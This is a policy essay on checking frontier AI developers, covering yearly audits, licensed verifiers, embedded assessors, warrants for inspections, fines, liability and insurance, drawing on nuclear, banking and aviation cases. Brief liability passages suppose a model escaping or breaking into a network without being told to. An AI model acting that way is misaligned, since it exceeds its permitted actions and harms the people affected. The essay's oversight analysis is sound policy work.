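A regulator needs a way to check what companies report. People often use the word "audit" for three different checks. In an audit in the strict sense, an outsider checks whether a company followed its own rules. In an assessment, an outsider judges whether those rules are good enough. In an inspection, government officials visit the company and examine it themselves.

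A developer's framework might promise that no engineer will use a new model before the company has tested it. If engineers use the model untested, an auditor who reads the access logs should find the violation. If the framework never made that promise, the auditor would find no violation, and only an assessor would object that the company ought to have such a rule. An official stationed in the company's offices might notice the same day that engineers were using the model.

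### The yearly audit

Under the July FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives, every large developer would have to hire an auditor once a year. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not tie the fee to the results. The auditor would have access to records, staff and systems, but the developer could forbid note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. Those limits are sensible for model weights, but they would make it harder to compare hundreds of access records with a testing schedule.

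The auditor would then report whether the company "substantially complied" with its framework, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the company would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Under Secretary would get the unredacted version under a general rule on redactions, but the audit clause entitles the Attorney General, who might have to sue, only to the redacted one.

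An auditor who arrives eleven months after a violation has to rely on what the company recorded at the time. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made as events happen and truly independent verification. The July text requires developers to keep their audit reports for years, but it doesn't require them to log who used which model and when. Companies that take security seriously probably log this already, so requiring them to keep the records would add little cost.

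### What a licensed verifier would do

The largest developers would also need an IVO to assess their models. To be licensed as an IVO, an applicant would submit a plan covering its tests and methods, how it would prescribe and check corrections, how it would keep up with new technology, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

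Read literally, that is a very high bar, since there is no accepted test for loss of control. If no applicant met it, developers would never have to retain an IVO, because that duty starts only a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. Suppose the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the licensing rules came out on time at the end of June, and the first license followed three months later. Developers would then have until the end of September 2028 to retain an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until March 2029.

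An IVO would have a right of access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose security rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The report would have to describe any material limit on the IVO's access. If the IVO later decided that a favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to say so. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then consider an emergency order.

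The bill is weakest when a problem is serious but not yet imminent. Suppose an IVO finds that a company's monitoring misses a third of staged attempts to steal the weights. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do and replies that it will look at the problem next year. The IVO then writes that this is inadequate. The bill would fine the company for refusing access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting what it had done, but its list of violations doesn't include declining to fix the monitoring.

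Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, supports the bill but has asked for the same gap to be closed, so that the government can push companies to fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent." An earlier draft had a stronger remedy, which Hadfield described in the Washington Examiner: an attorney general could ask a court to block deployment if a verifier found a product too dangerous to release. A milder option would be to make an IVO's corrections binding unless the company persuades the Under Secretary that they are unnecessary.

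The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if its plan was misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that impaired its work, if it lost its independence or if its methods became obsolete. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the license if a model the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the weakness, recommended an adequate correction and been ignored. This exception encourages IVOs to be candid, but also to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness. Because a long list can make the most important weaknesses hard to find, the licensing rules should require IVOs to rank their recommendations.

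Revocation would be almost the only penalty a careless IVO faced. The bill makes IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity has a practical justification, since a small organization could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar claim. But Congress could have capped an IVO's liability for gross negligence instead of removing it.

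### Assessors already working inside the companies

Some developers have given outsiders access without being legally required to. In METR's pilot of February and March 2026, the four participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted, except where its report noted otherwise. Such a statement is worth requiring because readers can't judge for themselves whether redacted material matters.

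Anthropic went further on October 15, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. They are embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators with ongoing access inside a developer. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

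In an assessment published in November, METR used access to internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Without such access, outsiders can time a company's releases, but they can't easily tell whether faster progress comes from AI, more chips or more staff.

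Anthropic said that the evidence it redacted could help other developers speed up. That worry is reasonable, but a company with something to hide would give the same reason. The public has to trust METR that the redacted evidence supports the estimate, whereas a regulator with access to the full version could check for itself. The July FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary and the Attorney General the right to read full IVO reports, but no federal law gives anyone the same right to METR's evidence.

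METR's earlier work on Anthropic's February risk report relied on less information. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had a version of the report with five passages that the public version left out, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. That was enough to find bad reasoning, but it would probably not have been enough to discover that engineers were using an untested model, because reviewers have to know about a problem to ask about it.

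OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI behavior) and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Using several assessors brings in more expertise, but problems outside all four scopes may go unexamined.

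Few of these organizations are fully independent of the industry. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that METR receives compute credits from the labs it works with, and Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire. A strict reading of the FRONTIER Act's independence test could therefore exclude some of the most experienced people, while a lenient one would let in firms that depend on the industry for money. It would be sensible to license the experienced groups on condition that they give up such ties within a fixed period, and to replace the compute credits with public money.

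### Nuclear plants and banks

Anthropic likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but they lack examiners' legal powers. The government sends examiners into a bank whether or not the bank consents. They can look into all of its affairs, and a banker who lies to them commits a crime. METR has access under an agreement that Anthropic was free to refuse.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the program after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. NRC regulations require a plant to give an inspector office space and the same immediate access as a regular employee, and they forbid the plant's staff to warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The ban on warnings would be useful in an AI company, where a message can reach the whole engineering team in seconds.

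| Check | Who chooses the checker | What access rests on | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act audit | Developer | Statute, if enacted | Redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act IVO | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Statute, if enacted | Redacted report |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Agreement | METR's report, with redactions |
| Nuclear resident inspector | NRC | Federal regulation | Most inspection reports |
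| Resident bank examiner | Banking regulator | Statute | Very little |

The SAFE AI draft is closest to the last two rows, because the government's own evaluators would work inside the companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal, also proposes placing examiners inside companies, modeled on the oversight of nuclear plants and large financial institutions. It notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in contractors' factories to watch weapons being built, while outside researchers usually arrive at AI companies only after something has gone wrong.

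An inspector stationed at a company may still miss serious problems. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, acid leaked for years and ate a football-sized hole almost through the lid of the reactor. Resident inspectors were there throughout, but the hole went unnoticed until workers repairing the lid found it in March 2002. Inspectors can also notice a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its examiners had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks.

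Inspectors can also come to adopt the views of the companies they inspect. In 2009, the Columbia professor David Beim reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its staff had grown too deferential to the banks. To prevent this, the NRC has limited how long an inspector can stay at one plant, and federal law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently supervised. An AI inspector would face a stronger temptation than nuclear inspectors or bank examiners do, because the company being inspected might offer several times a government salary.

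### When the company chooses and pays

An outside auditor that depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient this year. Suppose an independent verification organization (IVO) makes $10 million a year in profit from each of its four clients and finds a serious weakness at one of them. If it reports the weakness, there is a 20% chance that the client will move to another IVO, an expected loss of $2 million a year. If it keeps quiet, there is a 2% chance that the regulator will find out and revoke its license. It would then lose all four clients, so the expected loss is $0.8 million a year. Reporting the weakness would be more profitable only if the chance of revocation exceeded 5%.

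The proposals address only the crudest version of this problem. The FRONTIER Act would ban tying an auditor's fee to the results. Anthropic's draft bill would similarly let labs pay evaluators if the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Neither rule addresses the calculation above, in which the fee is fixed and the threat is to hire somebody else. The six companies in the White House accord, which must hire auditors by December 31, are also choosing those auditors themselves.

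The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) identifies the same weakness in current practice, where safety claims rest on tests by the company or by vendors it selected. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and handle their funding. The July FRONTIER Act leaves most of the problem to regulation. The Under Secretary would write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were still independent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, takes that report as a sign that Congress remembers the lessons of finance. Before the 2008 crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in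 2006.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix auditors' incentives comes from a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in 2013. Plants in Gujarat already had to submit yearly pollution audits by private firms that the plants chose and paid.

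The researchers randomly put 233 of 473 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old system. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so auditors no longer competed for the work, and a central fund paid them a flat fee. Soon after the auditors' visits, independent engineers did back-checks, measuring the same smokestacks and pipes again at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

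Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more honestly at the plants they did not have to please. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

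The last result is the most encouraging, because honest reports would do little good if companies ignored them. An important limitation for anyone copying the experiment is that it tested random assignment, central payment and back-checks together at the same plants, so the results can't cleanly show how much each contributed.

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers would pay into a fund according to their size, and the regulator would pay the independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers would still bear the cost, but they could no longer withhold payment from an IVO.

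Random assignment is harder with few companies than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many audit firms. If six developers needed an IVO and only three were licensed, a draw would often send a company the same IVO again, or one whose staff had just left a competitor. An IVO might also need months to learn a developer's systems. The regulator could instead exclude known conflicts, assign each IVO to a developer for a fixed term of perhaps three years, and then rotate. The IVO's honesty depends on the company having no say in the choice, and a fixed rotation achieves that about as well as a lottery.

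Back-checks would work for only part of what an IVO does. An engineer can measure a smokestack again the next day and get a comparable number, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Still, much of an IVO's work is repeatable. A second team could rerun a tenth of the tests, reread a random 200 transcripts or stage the same attempts to steal the weights. The July text lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings. If some of these were ordered at random, they would serve as back-checks, and the IVO would not know in advance which parts of its work would be repeated.

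The regulator would need such checks more than Gujarat's did because it would have far fewer reports to compare. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so false reports showed up as a cluster of readings just below the limit. Six AI developers reporting twice a year would produce 12 reports. If an honest IVO would approve 80% of them and a lenient one 95%, the regulator would expect about ten approvals from the honest IVO and eleven from the lenient one, and could not tell them apart by counting approvals.

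### Boeing

American aviation shows the risk of a regulator delegating its checks and then losing track of them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so the law lets it authorize the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing paid the employees authorized at its company and managed their careers.

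Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't know. In its 2020 report, the House transportation committee described a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

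An IVO would be more independent of its client than these employees were of Boeing, since it would be a separate organization that could lose its license. But the regulator could still know too little to catch omissions. The FAA had relied on Boeing's staff for the details, which made it less able to notice that one was missing. An AI regulator that only read IVO reports could have the same problem. The IVO could also make an honest mistake because the developer had not told it about a late change.

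Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each person who acts on its behalf and to give them advisers inside the agency. But in January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. Later that year, the head of the FAA told senators that the agency had relied too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections, and the FAA put more inspectors in the factories.

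### Private verifiers or public inspectors

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the general case for private verifiers in papers on what they call regulatory markets. In these markets, the government chooses the outcomes it wants, and companies must buy oversight from licensed private regulators, which compete to find better ways of achieving those outcomes. A private firm can hire in weeks, pay close to what the labs pay and drop a test that has stopped working, while an agency might need a year to do any of these. Fathom adds that the FRONTIER Act would not fix one testing method in law. If three IVOs use different methods, one may catch what the others miss.

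But competing for clients can also reward leniency. To counter this, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government license the verifiers and have the power to shut down bad ones. This works well when bad oversight soon causes visible harm, as with unreliable customer-service software, but less well for catastrophic risks, because a poor verifier could keep its license for ten years just because no catastrophe had happened yet. Assigning clients centrally would stop verifiers from competing on leniency, but would also weaken the competition that the model depends on. Verifiers could still compete on how well their findings survive back-checks, with the best ones getting more clients.

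Public inspectors have powers that a contract can't easily provide. Lying to them can be a federal crime. They can hold security clearances, which matters because a serious test of whether a model helps people build a nuclear weapon requires knowing how to build one. They can also share what they learn at one company with colleagues inspecting another, while an IVO would have to protect each client's secrets. Above all, they don't depend on the company for business. Rep. Sara Jacobs made this case in a statement from her office: "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception."

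Officials have their own loyalties, however. A president might tell inspectors to leave a favored company alone or punish a critic, and an inspector with full access could do great damage by complying. Hadfield, without taking a side, relayed in the Washington Examiner that when the government ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5, the company objected that officials had shown almost none of their evidence. Industry may also influence government testers. Tech Policy Press argues that evaluations by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, may be rigorous but are not independent of the industry.

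More inspections alone would not be enough either. In a related experiment in Gujarat, the regulator inspected a random group of plants more than twice as often as the rest. Officials cited more violations, but they caught no more of the extreme polluters, and average pollution barely changed. The regulator had already been using its judgment to visit the worst plants, so the extra visits mostly went to plants that polluted less.

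The two systems would work better together than either would alone. IVOs that the government assigns and pays could do most of the technical work, and a smaller group of officials could enter any company, repeat a sample of that work and follow up on tips. The officials would keep enough expertise to recognize a bad report, an ability the FAA had partly lost. A private assessor's published report would make it harder for an administration to hide an inconvenient finding. The July FRONTIER Act contains only the private half, since it gives officials no power to inspect a developer's premises. The SAFE AI draft supplies much of the public half, and how well it worked would depend on whether the government could hire the people it needed.

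### Inspections and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of a plumbing and electrical business refused to let in a federal workplace-safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with the owner. But the Court made these warrants easy to get. The inspector doesn't need to suspect a violation and can instead show that the visit follows a neutral plan, such as a random draw. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the visit can still be a surprise.

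Some industries are so closely regulated that inspectors need no warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police searched a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen car parts under a state law that allowed warrantless inspections. The Supreme Court upheld the law because it met three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulation, and the statute must substitute for a warrant by telling owners to expect inspections and limiting the time, place and scope of those inspections.

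*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made this exception look narrower. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and a hotel owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the rule 5–4 because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before facing punishment. It refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, and noted that it had put only four industries in that category: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

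Frontier AI has almost no history of federal regulation, so a developer would have a good argument that its industry, like hotels, is not closely regulated. The government's best answer comes from *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines. The Court said that a long history of regulation can't be the only test, because otherwise a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never be subject to warrantless inspection. A detailed federal AI statute might therefore help make the industry closely regulated, which would justify the statute's own warrantless inspections, but Congress would be unwise to rely on that.

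A statute could avoid most of the risk by matching the procedure to the kind of inspection. For records, the regulator could issue a written demand that the company can challenge within a few days, and the company would have to preserve everything in the meantime. Under *Patel*, officers may guard a register while a judge considers the request, and an order against deleting logs is the digital equivalent. For surprise visits, inspectors could get a warrant under a neutral plan. If a model is escaping, the long-standing exception for emergencies lets officials act without a warrant.

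Permanent government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI draft, are harder to fit into this scheme because getting a new warrant every day would be impractical. The statute would need to satisfy *Burger* by specifying which offices and systems the evaluators may enter, for what purposes and under whose supervision. It could, for example, limit their access to work on frontier models and keep them out of customers' private conversations unless a judge agrees.

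Using private verifiers doesn't fully avoid the problem. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court treated drug tests by private railroads as government searches because federal rules required or strongly encouraged them. A developer could argue the same about an IVO that the law forces it to admit. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer that refuses an IVO's request for access could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, and the text provides no way to challenge a request before the penalties begin. A clause allowing a quick appeal, with the disputed records preserved until the decision, would answer the objection in *Patel* and delay access by only a few days.

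## Fines, lawsuits and deterrence

An inspector who finds a violation changes little unless the company has something to lose. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of how much that has to be. Becker assumed that offenders weigh their gain from an offense against the expected penalty, which is the size of the sanction multiplied by the probability of having to bear it. A company that reasons this way obeys a rule when:

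probability of the fine × size of the fine > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a developer would earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model before finishing the tests its framework promises, and has a 20% chance of getting caught and fined. The fine would have to be $2.5 billion for the expected penalty to equal the gain. The July FRONTIER Act's main penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. Over 180 days the maximum fine is $180 million, so the expected penalty is at most $36 million and the developer's expected net gain is at least $464 million.

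Prosecutors could seek a larger penalty if the same conduct broke several duties. Ten separate violations would raise the maximum to $1.8 billion and the expected penalty to $360 million, which is still too little. Daily fines also add up to less when the regulator works fast. If engineers used an untested model for two days before an inspector noticed, the company would owe at most $2 million for that violation. Daily fines work well for late reports, because the company can end the fines by filing, but poorly for early releases, which may earn most of their money or do most of their damage in the first few weeks.

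Doubling the chance of getting caught to 40% would halve the necessary fine to $1.25 billion. Becker noted that raising fines costs the government less than hiring investigators. But the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on ordinary crime in 2013 and found that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Companies with legal departments may calculate more carefully than ordinary criminals do, so his finding only partly applies to them. Very large fines also frighten careful developers. A developer with a 1% chance of breaking a rule by accident and getting caught would face an expected cost of $25 million from a $2.5 billion fine, and might spend money on lawyers instead of testing.

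### Motives the calculation leaves out

Companies also care about their reputations, though how much depends on whom they hurt. Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues studied American companies that had misstated their accounts and found in 2008 that the loss of reputation cost them more than seven times as much as the legal penalties. An earlier study by Karpoff and others found almost no such loss for companies that broke environmental laws. The likely reason is that cheated investors stop trusting a company, while the people its pollution harms are often not its customers. Catastrophic AI risk looks more like pollution, because most victims of an engineered epidemic would never have bought anything from the developer.

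Contracts can fill some of the gap. A bank might insist on the right to cancel if its AI supplier breaks federal safety law, and the government can bar a company from federal work. For a developer with large public contracts, a ban could hurt more than any fine in the FRONTIER Act.

The calculation also treats a company as one person, although a manager makes the decision and the shareholders pay the fine. A manager who skipped the tests to meet a release date might collect a bonus and leave before the case reached court. Under the July text, individuals face prison only for willfully defying an emergency order. In 2002, Congress required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts and made willfully false certification punishable by up to 20 years in prison. It could apply the same rule to statements that a company followed its AI safety framework.

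Many people at these companies would follow the rules without any threat, and a small fine can weaken their willingness to do so. In a 2000 study of ten day-care centers in Haifa, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that late pickups roughly doubled at the six centers that began fining parents for them, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for the extra time. A developer could come to see a fine of $1 million a day as the price of an early release.

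### The penalties on offer

| Law or bill | Status | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for registration failures; up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Bill | At least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Civil penalties |
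| MONITOR Act | Bill | Refusal of permission to release a model |
| California SB 53 | In force | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with fines available since August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

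The California figure comes from Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Illinois's law takes effect on the same day as New York's and, according to FPF, is part of the same emerging pattern of requirements and enforcement. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced the SAFE AI outline in November, promising civil penalties but giving no amounts.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, or $1.1 billion a day. The FRONTIER Act's standard penalty of $1 million a day would come to $365 million over a full year, or 0.09% of that revenue, while the European maximum would be about $12 billion. A lab that only just passes the bill's revenue test for a large developer takes in about $17 million a year, so the same $365 million would be more than 20 times its annual revenue.

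A fine set as a percentage of revenue adjusts to the size of the company, but it does little to deter a lab with almost no revenue, so the European law also includes a fixed sum. Neither amount depends on how much the company gained from the violation. Federal criminal law already lets courts fine an offender up to twice the gain from a crime or the loss it caused. If a company had a 20% chance of having to pay, the fine would have to be five times the gain to cancel the expected profit. A sensible maximum for the FRONTIER Act would be the highest of three figures: the daily amount, a share of revenue, and several times the gain.

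Even a large fine can be a weak deterrent. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, to settle charges that it had broken an earlier privacy order. Its share price rose the day the news came out, presumably because investors had feared something worse.

The U.S. House of Representatives text also has some drafting problems. A large developer that runs a frontier model without registering would face a special fine of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. The bill's general $1 million penalty covers the whole section that contains the registration duty, so a prosecutor could claim the larger sum, but courts usually prefer the specific rule. In the part on IVOs, the list of punishable violations includes the clause that lets state attorneys general opt in, which imposes no duty on developers. It omits the next clause, which requires developers to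 keep assessment records for five years. The drafters probably meant to cite the recordkeeping clause. As written, a very large developer could discard those records without being fined under that part of the bill.

AGORA's copy of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the opposite problem of penalties that can be too harsh. A developer that failed to hand over requested information would owe at least $1 million a day, however minor or innocent the failure, and the bill would give judges no power to reduce that amount.

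### From advice to prosecution

A regulator whose only penalty is a lawsuit will mostly do nothing, because a lawsuit is too severe for minor violations such as a badly written report. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of enforcement, with advice at the base, then warnings, fines and criminal charges, and the loss of a license at the top. The regulator normally starts at the bottom, moves up if the company resists and comes back down when it cooperates. They argued that persuasion works better when both sides know the regulator could impose a much harsher penalty.

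If a developer's engineers were using an untested model, the regulator could first call the company and explain what its framework requires. If the engineers carried on, the regulator could send a formal warning, and then an order to stop until the tests were finished, with a deadline of perhaps three days. If the company ignored the order, the regulator would fine it. An executive who hid the model's use from inspectors could face prosecution.

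The best evidence for escalating penalties comes from pollution enforcement. Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer (2020) studied how the Environmental Protection Agency treats repeat violators of the Clean Air Act more severely than first offenders. In their model, treating every violation alike while collecting the same total in fines would raise the damage from pollution by 164%. That figure comes from a simulation, so its accuracy depends on how well the model describes the companies.

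Warnings alone have a weaker record. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) found that fining one American paper mill cut violations at mills across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, largely because the other mills learned that the regulator was serious about enforcement. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. In Australia, Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker (2009) tested the theory on businesses that the competition regulator had investigated and found only limited support for it. Escalation therefore seems worthwhile if the regulator occasionally uses the more severe sanctions.

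The July FRONTIER Act lacks the middle of the enforcement pyramid. The Under Secretary can give advice and can order an extra assessment of a very large developer, but can't order an ordinary correction. The next step is asking the Attorney General to sue, followed by an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophe. The bill also lets a developer ignore its IVO's recommendations, a gap that Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, found in the June draft. The agency might try to close this gap with its general rulemaking power, but courts have become skeptical of such improvisation, so Bullock wanted the statute to include a clear power to address it. Trahan's office signaled that it might add one, but the July text doesn't include it.

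Another limit of Ayres and Braithwaite's approach is that it assumes the regulator will deal with the company again and can follow a lenient first response with a stricter one. This matters more for AI than for paper mills, because nobody can reverse the publication of a dangerous model's weights. For irreversible violations, the regulator should start with penalties close to the most severe available.

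Escalation can also reward confession. Suppose a developer has already broken the rule in the first example and expects a 20% chance of a $2.5 billion fine. Keeping quiet costs it an expected $500 million. If the regulator fined companies that came forward at once $490 million, confessing would be cheaper, and the violation would still have earned almost nothing. Lowering that fine to $100 million would bring in more confessions but leave a profit of $400 million, so companies might break the rule and then confess.

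### Suing for harm

A company can be fined for breaking a rule even if nobody gets hurt, whereas liability makes it pay for the harm it causes, whether or not a regulator had written a rule against what it did. The threat of a lawsuit can therefore influence decisions that no official knows about.

Most such lawsuits allege negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. The Hand formula, a test named after the judge in a 1947 case, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If a $10 million filter would halve a 0.1% annual chance of a $50 billion disaster, it would prevent $25 million of expected harm a year, so a developer that refused to pay for it would be negligent under this test. In court, however, the victims would have to establish those probabilities, which experts disagree about enormously, and the company would have most of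 the evidence. A published safety framework would help the victims, because a company that broke its own rules would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model state bill that would apply this rule to catastrophic harm from frontier models. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. According to the institute's summary, the bill would also allow class actions, forbid liability waivers and forced arbitration, and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury. A developer could not use a contract to make someone else cover its losses.

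Strict liability spares victims from having to prove negligence, and it also gives developers a reason to consider whether a product is worth releasing at all. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it skipped a worthwhile precaution, so a careful company has no reason to consider the danger that remains. Under strict liability, it pays for that harm too. The objection is that a developer would pay for the harm its model does but can't charge for most of the good. If a model speeds up medical research that saves thousands of lives, the developer collects only a subscription fee. Full liability for every harm could keep such a model off the market.

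### Actions nobody intended

Theft and hacking laws usually require intent, so they are hard to apply when a model breaks into a company's network without being told to, since the developer may not have intended the break-in. Any rule for a model's unintended actions, such as the one in the SAFE AI draft, has to specify whether the developer is liable in every case or only if it was careless.

Liability for harm caused by AI could follow any of several existing rules. An employer usually pays for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even against instructions. The keeper of a tiger pays for the harm it does if it escapes, however strong the cage was. The manufacturer of an ordinary product pays if a defect caused the harm. The rule for tigers fits an escaped research model quite well, because the developer chose to keep something dangerous and the victims had no say. It fits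 less well when a customer has given a model broad permissions and told it to work unsupervised, because the customer could have prevented the harm more easily than the developer.

California adopted a narrower rule in 2025. Under AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The victim must still prove the rest of the case, including what caused the harm. It seems that a federal law should do at least this much, because otherwise a developer could gain a legal advantage by supervising its models less.

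Several federal proposals would change who can sue over AI. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let individuals, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general sue developers. A company that deploys a model could be held liable in place of a developer that is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, and could then seek the money back from the developer, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. That would give American companies a reason to be careful about which foreign models they use. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). In October, Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

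Others want to protect developers from lawsuits in exchange for disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give developers a conditional shield if they disclosed how a model was trained and specified, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). In Illinois, SB 3444 would limit suits over "critical harms," which include death or serious injury to at least 100 people. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that a developer would qualify if it published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. This clause would therefore protect a developer whose carelessness seriously injured 110 people, but not one whose carelessness injured 90. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page adds that a developer could satisfy the bill's requirements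 by agreeing to follow the EU's rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Because publishing a report costs much less than paying for a catastrophe, a shield like this would increase disclosure but remove most of the deterrence.

### When the damage exceeds the company

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets runs a 0.1% annual risk of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year. A safeguard that halves the risk and costs $100 million a year would prevent $250 million of expected harm annually, so it is well worth buying.

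The developer's calculation is different because it can't lose more than its $20 billion. Its expected loss is only $20 million a year, and the safeguard would reduce that by $10 million, so strict liability gives it no reason to spend the $100 million. If the disaster happened, the victims would receive four cents for each dollar of damage, and no one could sue after human extinction.

Compulsory insurance would put more money at stake. The safeguard in the example pays for itself once the developer and its insurers together stand to lose $200 billion, because halving a 0.1% risk of that loss saves $100 million a year. An insurer with that much at risk would want to inspect the developer and would charge it less for better precautions. But no insurer sells anything close to $200 billion of cover for one company. Cyber insurance premiums worldwide total roughly $15 billion a year. Insurers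 also lack the loss records needed to set a price, and in January 2026 American insurers began using standard forms that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

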